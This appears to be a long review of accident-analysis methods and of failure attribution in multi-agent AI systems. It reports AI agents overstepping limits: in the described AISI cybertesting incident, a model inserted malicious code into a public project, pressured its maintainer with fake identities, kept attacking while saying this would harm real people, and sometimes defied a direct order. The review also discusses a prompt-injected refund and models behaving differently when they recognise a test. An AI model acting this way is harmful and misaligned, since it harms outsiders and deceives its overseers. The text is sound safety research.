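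### Possible couplings and the ones that mattered

FRAM's more serious problem is that it describes how functions could affect one another but provides no test of which coupling mattered. The function "To hold formation" depends on battery power, the correction rule, the planned spacing and the position estimate. After a collision, an investigator cannot determine from the diagram alone which of these to change.

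Hollnagel would reply that FRAM is mainly meant to show how people do something, whereas methods such as STAMP focus on why it went wrong. This defence is fair when engineers use FRAM to understand or design a system, but less fair when researchers use it to explain an accident. Another reply is that analysts also draw instantiations, which are versions of the model for particular states of the system. These narrow the search by showing which couplings were active at the time. But a coupling can be active without having made any difference to the collision, since the drones use battery power on every flight.

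Slater (2025), in *The Full Set*, offers a better answer by proposing that analysts add numerical information to each function and simulate how small disturbances spread. For the swarm, they would add the 0.3 response and the number of neighbours, then vary each to see whether the drones still collided. Analysts would identify causes mostly from the simulation, although the FRAM model might help them decide what to include in it. Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau, in *Application of Functional Resonance Analysis Method and System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes*, reviewed studies from 2004 to 2021 that combined FRAM or STAMP with other techniques, including simulation with many random runs. They report better results, but only for the specific settings studied.

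*Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* (Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues, 2025) shows why a test is necessary. It compares how the two methods deal with delays by applying both to a published model of a community that shares a natural resource, such as water, and depends on others to maintain the canals or roads that give access to it. One author used FRAM and another used STPA, and they compared results only after finishing their models.

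Neither diagram showed delays directly. FRAM's software delays a function until its preconditions and resources are available, so the analyst has to decide in advance what happens if one is late. With STPA, the analyst found that late maintenance or late changes to fees could make the system collapse. Demmer and colleagues say that STPA's search for unsafe control actions does not explicitly consider missing or delayed commands. This is hard to reconcile with the *STPA Handbook*, which lists late and missing commands as standard types of unsafe control action.

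The two methods led to similar conclusions about the main problems, and Demmer and colleagues do not prefer either. They suggest using STPA first to prevent foreseeable hazards, then FRAM to work out how to cope with disruptions that nobody can prevent. They also warn that different analysts may draw different FRAM models of the same process, and that both methods are difficult to validate. They could have partly checked their analyses by lengthening one delay at a time in the community model's equations and calculating whether the system collapsed, but they do not report doing so.

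## Re-running the system to find the cause

With software agents, investigators can sometimes restore the system to an earlier moment, change one thing and let it run again. This turns the counterfactual test into an experiment, which was impossible for the two aircraft over the Amazon because nobody could repeat the flights with the Legacy's transponder switched on. One run is rarely enough, because the agents may act differently each time.

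### Naming the agent and the step

Most of this work concerns multi-agent AI systems, which divide a task among several agents. Each agent is usually a language model with its own instructions and tools. One might plan, another search the web and a third write code. They take turns, and a log records each turn as a step. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused the system to fail.

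Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If "run up to t" means everything that has happened by step t, the decisive step is

t* = the smallest t for which every possible continuation of the run up to t ends in failure

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*.

Researchers usually test attribution methods against labels from experts who have read the logs. The first such benchmark was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It has 184 failures, each with one labelled step. Methods that used the language model GPT-4o identified the right agent a little over half the time but the right step only about 13% of the time.

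Chen and colleagues think the problem is partly the logs, which record each agent's output but not its input. If an agent reports a wrong date, for example, its output would look the same whether it misread a correct source or copied another agent's mistake. They estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from these logs.

Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with the inputs included. The failures come from three systems: Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. The table shows the results when GPT-4o searched the logs and knew the correct answer to the task or the test results:

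| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full log and re-execution | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The full log helped far more than re-execution did. Across the 220 failures, the gain from re-execution amounts to about six more correctly named steps. The reason may lie in how the method works:

1. GPT-4o reads the log and proposes up to three suspect steps. For each, it describes what the agent should have produced.
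2. The program replays the run up to a suspect step and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake.
3. It lets the agents take three more steps and checks whether they now behave as expected.

Chen and colleagues stopped each re-run after three steps because longer runs brought in more random variation, and because many failures came from the design of the system, so correcting one step might not make the run succeed. This is reasonable, but it means the method tests only whether a correction improves the next few steps, which is a weaker test than the counterfactual one of whether the task would have succeeded.

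Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, the analysis identified the right step in 52% of cases when the mistake was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until other agents have acted on it.

They also tried GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well. These models are all at least a year old, so newer ones would probably score higher. A full log will probably still help newer models, because they cannot read inputs that nobody recorded.

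### When experts choose different steps

These accuracy figures rest on the assumption that each failure has one right answer, but TraceElephant's three annotators initially disagreed on some cases. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreements between annotators instead. The team hired three experts to annotate 289 logs from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent, which became the benchmark MP-Bench. Each expert worked alone, marked every step that seemed to have led to the failure, and wrote down what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Experts differed on the failure-inducing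 step in up to about 60% of cases.

Experts disagree partly because they expect different strategies. If an agent starts writing code before anyone has searched the web, an expert who expected a search will mark that step as a mistake, while another may consider it a reasonable start. In and colleagues conclude that several attributions can be valid at once.

They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o3-mini, GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-8B to find the steps. Each model analysed every log three times, and the steps it named most often went to the top of its list. The score measures how well this list matches the experts' list, with 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the Magentic-One logs, scoring 0.44 against 0.13 for a random list. On the shorter Captain-Agent logs it scored 0.79 against 0.31. Combining models from different families raised the best Magentic-One score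 to 0.50.

In and colleagues argue that models had looked bad at failure attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is a fair criticism, since a model that names a step many experts would accept still scores nothing if the label is a different step. But a high score on MP-Bench shows that a model agrees with experts, who also only read the logs. A step that one expert marked may be a cause the others overlooked, or it may be that expert's mistake. Re-running the task with a different action at that step would help to distinguish the two, but it could not settle whether the agent ought to have searched the web first.

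### Redrawing one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that does follow re-runs to the end. It relies on the fact that a language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation may act differently. To test step k, the tool works as follows:

1. Keep all the steps before k as they were.
2. Redraw step k, which means giving the same model exactly the same instructions and history and letting it choose again.
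3. Let the run continue to its end, with the model making every later choice afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and count how many runs end in failure.
5. Compare this share with the original outcome, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with instructions to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the decision can prevent the refund. Redrawing the refund command makes little difference, even though it is the obvious step to blame, because the agent has already decided by then.

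However, redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones. Suppose the agent refuses the refund in half the runs when we redraw its decision. If we redraw the order look-up instead, the agent also has to decide again, so it refuses in half of those runs too. The look-up then seems to matter as much as the decision, although it had nothing to do with the refund.

Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which a redraw still makes a measurable difference. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, and in the example it is the decision. In a synthetic test with three steps, the rule correctly picked the middle one, which Shah had made pivotal.

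The step that the rule picks depends on how many times the investigator re-runs the system. If redrawing a step prevents the failure in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 re-runs will all fail, in which case the investigator will choose an earlier step. With thousands of re-runs, even a very slight chance of preventing the failure would be enough for the investigator to choose a late step.

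A redraw also tests only for bad luck. If a mistake in an agent's instructions leads it to make the same wrong choice every time, redrawing that choice changes nothing, so the method finds no effect at that step. This would be a serious gap if investigators used redraws alone, because the design flaws that Chen and colleagues describe are likely to be of this kind. Similarly, the drones' controllers follow fixed rules, so running them again from the same state would produce the same collision.

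Shah's tool offers four other interventions that can help. An investigator can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to a different model from step k onwards. Correcting the faulty instructions and re-running would show their effect. But the investigator would have to suspect the instructions first, whereas a redraw requires no theory about what went wrong.

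Exact replay can also be difficult. Hosted models may give different outputs even with randomness set to zero, because the arithmetic varies slightly with how many requests the provider processes together. Shah therefore measures how often a replayed agent takes the same action as before. Tool actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund also can't be undone for a re-run, so the demonstrations use imitation tools.

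### Sharing the credit between steps

Testing one step at a time gives misleading totals when a failure needs two mistakes together. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, so each seems fully responsible, and their effects add up to 200%.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a total among contributors who act together. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in a set S stay as they were and the model redraws all the others. If the steps are added one at a time to an initially empty S, each step's contribution is the change in v(S) when it is added. Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders. The values add up to the total effect, which is the difference in the probability of failure between keeping every step and redrawing every step.

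Suppose a failure needs mistakes at both step 1 and step 2, and that a redrawn step never goes wrong. If we add step 1 first, it contributes 0, because step 2 is still correct. Adding step 2 then makes failure certain, so step 2 contributes 1. In the opposite order, step 1 contributes 1 and step 2 contributes 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each step a Shapley value of 1/2.

Shah tested the method on an artificial system of this type. The correct total was 0.91, which implies that a redrawn step still went wrong with probability 0.3, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The exact value for each step is then

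½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for a step that played no part. By the same arithmetic, redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to 1.61, well above the true total.

The drone collision requires the false position (A), the permissive filter (B) and the bunching (C). These factors can be added in six orders, and the last one added contributes everything. Each factor comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's responsibility scores, these shares add up to 1.

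An even split is easy to over-interpret because different causal structures can produce it. If two drones receive false positions and either error alone would have caused the collision, each error gets 1/2. Two mistakes also get 1/2 each when the failure needs both of them. Engineers have to remove both causes to prevent the failure in the first case, but only one in the second. Anyone choosing a repair therefore needs the separate values of v(S) as well as the final shares.

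The method can also give credit to a step that only carries out an earlier decision. In the refund example, suppose the agent would refuse if it decided again. Keeping either the decision or the refund command is then enough to produce the refund, so the definition gives each of them 1/2, although Shah calls it a category error to blame the command.

The amount of computing needed is also a problem. The Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant averaged about 29 model calls, and 29 steps form more than 500 million possible sets. Shah instead estimates the values from a random sample of orders and limits how much computing the tool may use.

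### Three rules for choosing a step

Even complete information about the probabilities would not tell an investigator which single step to name. Suppose that three software agents prepare the swarm's flights:

1. The planner chooses a formation that is too close. It does so 20% of the time.
2. The checker, whose job is to reject such plans, approves it. It misses half of them.
3. The launcher starts the flight. Nobody has asked it to check plans, but it happens to notice the problem and stops 10% of the time.

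The swarm collides. All the figures are illustrative. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every flight in too close a formation ends in a collision.

| Redrawn step | Probability of a collision | Reduction from 1 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Checker | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Launcher | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

An investigator who looks for the earliest error will name the planner. One who looks for a missed recovery, where an agent responsible for catching a mistake fails to catch it, will name the checker. One who follows Shah's rule and looks for the latest step that could still rescue the run will name the launcher, if there are enough re-runs to detect its effect. A hundred would normally be enough. With only 20, about two would end safely, the confidence interval would probably include zero, and the investigator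 would name the checker instead.

Chen and colleagues' approach gives two answers here. They say that if a verifier should have caught a mistake and did not, the decisive step is the verifier's, which in this case means the checker's. Under their formal definition, the decisive step is the launcher's, because failure became inevitable only when the launcher acted. After the checker's step, one launch in ten would still have been stopped. The answers differ because the verifier rule depends on who was supposed to do what, which the formal definition ignores.

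All three answers are consistent with the same facts, so an accuracy score for failure attribution partly measures whether the method and the annotators use the same rule. The choice of rule also matters little for prevention in this example. The risk on each flight is 0.09, the product of three probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the risk. The best step to change is the one that is easiest to improve, and none of the rules takes that into account.

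### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, used re-runs to investigate a real incident in 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent must find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations outside the test.

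Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

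AISI names several contributing factors:

- The agents pursued the goal persistently, and the challenge was hard.
- In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules.
- AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.
- No instruction told the agents not to use the internet in this way or to avoid deceiving people.
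- The monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran.

Internet access passes the counterfactual test, since the agents could not have reached the project's maintainer without it. But it does not explain why only some runs went wrong, because every run had it. The five other models had the same access in 44 runs and took no unsanctioned actions. Differences between the models explain part of this variation, though there were too few runs to rank the other five reliably.

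AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt was not necessary to produce the behaviour. The prompt may still have made it more likely.

An analyst also cannot treat the 10 runs as independent events, because some of the behaviour in one run may have been an effect of another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and material that later agents found and used. AISI had not set the agents up to cooperate.

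### Re-running the incident

In October 2026, AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on how the model's own dispositions contributed. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), focused on an obvious explanation. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters, so it may have acted as it did because it thought they were part of the exercise.

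To test this, the researchers restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In long tasks, the system periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, which in Shah's terms is an edit to the history. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The agent continued for up to 50 turns, while another program without internet access generated realistic fake responses to the agent's commands.

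They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification. In separate trials, they asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the test's scope.

| Change to the summary | Mythos 5's answers when asked | Mythos 5's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 clarifications | More often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope | Continued |
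| 16 clarifications | Mostly the same, and more often | Continued in all 25 trials |
| 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | Not part of this comparison | Continued in 3 of 25 trials |

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. This counts against the obvious explanation if the answers reflect the information that guided the actions. They may not, because answering a direct question is a different situation from being in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's training may have generalised differently to the two situations, but they don't know enough about the training to test this.

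The explicit order had a much larger effect. The clarifications already excluded the maintainer from the authorised targets, so the drop from 25 trials to 3 probably came from the order itself, which also told the model to undo what it had done. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly stress that three violations of a direct order are worrying, but the other 22 trials support the incident report's claim that missing instructions contributed.

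The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and as the attack went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its reasons were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. In 18 of 25 runs, a second model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime was evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test. It judged this to be evidence for a link in only one run.

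The supposed cause may be partly a consequence, as with the synchronised walkers on the Millennium Bridge. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They suggest training may have rewarded this, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

The researchers also had other models take over from the same point. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not continue. The mismatch between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

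All these trials began after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and prepared the attack, so they can show what would have stopped it at that point, but not why it took that route. A separate experiment used 100 invented scenarios in which a model had so far failed to solve a challenge but had not yet committed to an attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the four other models in 1% or fewer. The incident was therefore not just a product of one run's unusual history.

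### When a model recognises the test

A re-run is informative only if the investigator's change is the only important difference from the original. Here there was always another difference, because the original agent was connected to the real internet and the replays, for good reason, were not. A model that detects this may behave differently.

During a re-run, what the model concludes about its situation can distort the results in either direction. It may misbehave more if it concludes that its surroundings are fake, since nobody can get hurt, or less if it concludes that somebody is testing its conduct.

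In 89% of runs in the larger experiment, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Astra's figure of 32% may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

The problem is smaller for Mythos 5. In 9% of the replays, it considered whether the responses were simulated, and it continued the attack without any clarifications, as it had in the original. In 2% of runs in the larger experiment, it raised the possibility in its reasoning that this was a test of its conduct. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified this purpose 45% of the time, so its written reasoning may not reveal everything it could recognise.

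Anthropic's later models attacked much less often, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. The improvement could come from better training, from recognising the test, or from both, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

To test whether a model acts differently when it suspects a test, an experiment could vary the realism of the simulation while keeping the task the same. This would be better than comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, because that comparison only observes the model's suspicion and does not intervene on it. Something else, such as an especially implausible response from the simulator, might affect both what the model suspects and how it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues are working on more realistic simulations, though a model that gets better at spotting fakes could cancel out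 the gain.

Investigators cannot simply discard runs in which a model says its surroundings are fake. Mythos 5 said that real people were fake during the incident, and OpenAI reported signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, although the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in such runs as important evidence, even though it is unclear how often the same model would misbehave outside a test.

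## Tests of how far analysts and methods agree

Investigators can rarely re-run an accident, so their conclusions depend heavily on judgement. Experts who read the logs of failed AI agents often blamed different steps, and people who analyse crashes and hospital errors disagree too. Researchers have measured this disagreement by giving several analysts the same case and method, or by comparing published analyses of one accident.

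### Reliability and validity

A method is reliable if people get the same result each time they apply it to the same material. Intra-rater reliability is the agreement between one analyst's results on two occasions, and inter-rater reliability is the agreement between different analysts. Most of these studies measure validity as agreement with a reference analysis by experts. If analysts all make the same mistake, their results are reliable but not valid.

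Suppose two analysts draw diagrams of the drone collision with the same five boxes. There are 20 possible arrows between the boxes. Analyst 1 draws five of them, analyst 2 draws six, and three arrows appear in both diagrams (illustrative figures). If we treat the first diagram as a prediction of the second, the 20 possible arrows divide into:

- 3 hits (H), which both analysts drew
- 2 false alarms (FA), which only analyst 1 drew
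- 3 misses (M), which only analyst 2 drew
- 12 correct rejections (CR), which neither drew

The two simplest measures are:

- hit rate = H / (H + M) = 3/6 = 0.5
- false alarm rate = FA / (FA + CR) = 2/14 ≈ 0.14

An analyst who drew every possible arrow would have a perfect hit rate, so researchers also use the Matthews correlation, which takes all four numbers into account:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

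The coefficient here is 30/√6,300, or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the analysts disagreed about every arrow.

A low false alarm rate is easy to achieve in a large diagram. With 20 boxes there are 380 possible arrows. If the analysts drew only the same arrows as before, the false alarm rate would fall to about 0.005, although they would disagree about just as many arrows. The hit rate and the Matthews correlation are therefore more informative.

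### Thirty analysts and one crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a trial in which 30 people with safety-related jobs analysed this crash twice, four weeks apart. They used AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that relates contributing factors to a network of tasks. Each time, they received training and practised on the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, then had an hour for each analysis.

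The researchers supplied the contributing factors to isolate the effect of the methods. For AcciMap, participants placed 37 factors at the levels of the system and linked the factors to one another. For CAST, they assigned 17 factors to the commands and feedback in a ready-made control structure, then classified each as a type of control or feedback failure. For AcciNet, they did a similar exercise with 35 factors and a ready-made task network.

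The table gives average hit rates across all 30 participants for comparisons of each person's two analyses. For comparisons between analysts, it gives median hit rates for ten of the more experienced participants.

| Comparison | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, placing factors | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Same analyst, linking or classifying them | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Different analysts, placing factors | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
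| Different analysts, linking or classifying them | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Different analysts, both tasks together | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The researchers considered a hit rate above 0.8 acceptable, and none of the methods reached it. The median Matthews correlation between different analysts was 0.31 for AcciMap, 0.49 for CAST and 0.34 for AcciNet.

The result for AcciMap's links is the most worrying for anyone tracing emergent misbehaviour, because the links show how factors combined. Typically, one analyst's diagram contained only about a quarter of the links in another's. Participants were not much more consistent with their own earlier work. When they repeated the analysis after four weeks, only four of the 30 reached moderate to high agreement with their original links.

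Analysts agreed with each other most when they used CAST, possibly because of its control structure and simple categories, according to the study. But the participants did not have to draw the control structure, the step where analysts are most likely to differ. They also had less than half as many factors to place as with AcciMap, and classifying a factor from a short list is easier than choosing among more than a thousand possible links. The figures therefore reflect differences between the three exercises as much as differences between the three methods.

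The ten analysts form 45 pairs, and the study counts each pair twice, once in each direction. Each analyst also appears in many pairs. Both facts probably make CAST's advantage look more statistically certain than it is.

Other limits make it harder to apply the results to professional investigations. Only eight of the 30 participants reported medium or high expertise in AcciMap before the training, two in CAST and none in AcciNet. Most also knew little about road safety. Experienced analysts with more than an hour might agree more often. But real investigators have to find the contributing factors themselves, and according to the study, reliability would have been lower if participants had also had to build their own control structures and task networks.

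### A ferry and a hospital

Four published studies of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014, give some idea of how far analysts agree when they choose the causal factors themselves. Two studies used AcciMap and two used STAMP, the accident model behind CAST. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared the factors in each. The overlap was 65% between the STAMP studies and 38% between the AcciMap studies, but as low as 8% between studies that used different methods.

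Filho and colleagues call the overlap between the two methods "validity", but they did not compare either method with a reference analysis, so the figure can't show which was right. Some difference is also to be expected, because the methods are used to find different kinds of cause.

The percentages are not exact either. In a conference paper with the same main title, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) had put the overlap at 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap. Deciding whether two differently worded factors are the same probably requires some judgement. Two studies of each method are also too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts. Still, STAMP did better than AcciMap both here and in the Uber trial, which gives some support to the view that a more structured method helps analysts agree.

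Igene, Johnson and Long (2021), in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, tested AcciMap with 15 patient-safety practitioners from Scotland's National Health Service who had not used it before. After up to an hour of training, the participants worked in three teams of five for two hours. They analysed a case from an American hospital where staff confused two patients with similar names and began an invasive heart procedure on the wrong one.

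The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. Only one link, from the failure to identify the patient to the wrong procedure, appeared in all three diagrams. Part of the variation came from the amount of detail, as one team used a single box for several failed identity checks while others listed events separately. But the teams also disagreed about substance. For example, only two treated the patient's uninformed consent as a contributing factor in its own right.

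These differences affected what the teams recommended. No recommendation was common to all three teams, though each pair shared one. An external review of the case recommended better policy and training on identity checks. None of the teams recommended this, although all three had identified the mix-up as the direct cause.

### Agreement with experts

Agreement among analysts matters more because their answers are generally not close to an expert's. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' analyses using AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet with an expert analysis. All three methods produced similar, moderate results, which Hulme and colleagues considered unsatisfactory.

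Methods for predicting accidents have the same problem. In a similar test of STPA and two other methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, participants identified the most risks with STPA. But all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. In EAST-BL, analysts consider what would happen if links in the system broke, for instance if information failed to pass from one task to another. In Net-HARMS, they identify risks in individual tasks and then look for emergent risks, which arise when risks from different parts of the system interact.

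*Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice* (Salmon, King and colleagues, 2023) tested Net-HARMS and AcciMap with 67 healthcare practitioners in Australia. The participants predicted risks in giving patients medication and analysed a medication accident. With AcciMap, they mostly agreed with the experts about which level each factor belonged to, but only moderately about the links between factors. The Uber trial showed the same pattern. With Net-HARMS, their agreement with the experts was poor for both task risks and emergent risks, which is discouraging because the method explicitly asks analysts to look for harmful interactions.

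However, the experts' list may be incomplete. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode used a reference analysis that Dallat and Salmon had written and other experts had reviewed. A subject expert examined the participants' false alarms and judged some to be possible credible risks. A participant who notices a risk the experts missed gets a lower validity score, so a low score does not always mean a bad analysis.

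### Finding what one looks for

Agreement can also be misleading, because analysts may share the same assumptions. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* examines eight accident investigation manuals and finds that all use complex linear models, a type that includes the Swiss cheese model. The paper argues that the causes investigators find reflect the model they start with, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

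An investigator with such a manual would probably look for weak defences in the drone swarm, find the permissive filter and recommend a stricter one. Other investigators with the same manual would agree. None would have a reason to calculate the loop gain, so they might all miss that a gust of wind could start the next collision.

The Scottish teams may have assumed that the American hospital in the case faced some of the same pressures as Britain's health service. The case contained no explicit evidence about outside influences, so any factors at that level were guesses. Two teams suggested waiting times and targets, both familiar pressures in Britain, and one of those teams specified government targets.

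Factors other than the accident model also influence an investigation. *What you find is not always what you fix* argues that recommendations depend on more than the causes of an accident. It notes that researchers rarely apply modern accident models to investigations, although investigators are subject to many of the same influences as the people they study. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, also warns that many things can constrain an investigation even when those in charge promise to "leave no stone unturned".

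People may keep mistaken assumptions about safety even after an accident. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that people may explain the accident afterwards in a way that fits their existing theory, even if that theory did not lead them to expect it. They attribute this partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, explains why hindsight is a problem for investigators. They look back on events from outside, know how they ended, and have almost unlimited access to the facts, while the people involved had none of these advantages. A reader who knows that the Legacy collided with another aircraft over the Amazon may see its missing altitude signal as an obvious warning, but the controllers treated it as normal. Dekker recommends reconstructing how the situation looked to the people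 involved as it developed.

The accident studies described here could not detect hindsight bias, because the participants knew how each accident ended and so, presumably, did the experts who wrote the reference analyses. If hindsight led them all to blame the same person, the participants would appear reliable and accurate. Researchers could test for the bias by withholding the outcome from some analysts. In the comparison at the fertiliser plant, the STPA team did not know about the fire, but there was no matching team that did.

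### Kaloudi and Li's seven factors

Another way to compare methods is to ask what each is capable of in principle. Kaloudi and Li did this for STPA-SafeSec, FMVEA, Bayesian networks and Aven's framework. They used a list of factors that contribute to emerging risks, published by the International Risk Governance Council. They kept seven of the twelve and left out those, such as social dynamics, that they thought had little to do with the workings of an autonomous system. The table summarises their reasoning:

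| Factor | More favourable judgement | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific unknowns | Bayesian networks and Aven's framework | STPA-SafeSec and FMVEA are qualitative and cannot handle uncertainty |
| Loss of safety margins as parts become tightly coupled | STPA-SafeSec | FMVEA leaves out interactions, Aven's framework suits linear systems, and Bayesian networks cannot identify how likely dependencies are |
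| Positive feedback | STPA-SafeSec | The other methods have little or no ability to model change |
| Temporal complications, such as changes in structure | STPA-SafeSec | The other methods are static |
| Communication | Aven's framework, which searches forwards and backwards | STPA-SafeSec works from the top down and may lack detail |
| Information asymmetries between parts | Bayesian networks and Aven's framework | STPA-SafeSec ignores autonomous parts that might hide information, and FMVEA cannot analyse parts that learn |
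| Malicious motives and acts | None without reservations | Bayesian networks and Aven's framework may miss unlikely attacks, STPA-SafeSec lacks the attacker's view, and FMVEA covers only STRIDE threats to single parts |

These ratings are judgements based on earlier publications, and several are doubtful. A Bayesian network can represent dependence between components, as the drones' network showed, and does not require the assumption of independence that Kaloudi and Li blame for missed stealthy attacks. They acknowledge that dynamic fault trees could make up for some of the weakness of Aven's framework. They could have made the same allowance for Bayesian networks, which are ordinarily static but also have dynamic versions.

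They probably give STPA-SafeSec too much credit on positive feedback, since a control structure cannot show whether the drones' corrections grow. Their objection about parts that hide information applies less to STPA in general, because Mylius's later analysis of AI agents included misleading feedback as a causal factor.

The communication factor is supposed to cover information passing within the system and between it and its surroundings, but Kaloudi and Li mostly rate the methods on this factor by whether they search from the top down or from the bottom up. An analyst could search in both directions and still overlook a hidden channel between two drones.

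Kaloudi and Li do not name a best method overall. They suggest weighting the factors differently for different systems but propose no weights. They argue more convincingly that the methods have different strengths. In their ratings, STPA-SafeSec does best on interactions and feedback but cannot handle uncertainty, while Bayesian networks do the reverse. They therefore recommend using the methods together.

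### Whether to combine analyses

One response to disagreement between analysts is to treat it as a defect and try to reduce it. The other is to assume that different people notice different things, and to combine their results.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues that disagreement between analysts is a defect. If two analysts of the same accident recommend different changes, an organisation may miss an effective measure or adopt a dangerous one. The paper also argues that combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits.

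The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Dallat and colleagues. Individual participants did poorly with Net-HARMS, but pooling each group's results improved validity significantly, to a high level.

Both sides can be right, depending on how one combines the results. Suppose that an accident has 10 real contributing factors, and that 40 others seem plausible but made no difference. Each analyst has a 50% chance of naming each real factor and a 10% chance of naming each irrelevant one. If five analysts work independently, the expected results are as follows (illustrative figures):

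| Factors on the final list | Real | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Those named by one particular analyst | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Those named by at least one of the five | 9.7 | 16.4 |
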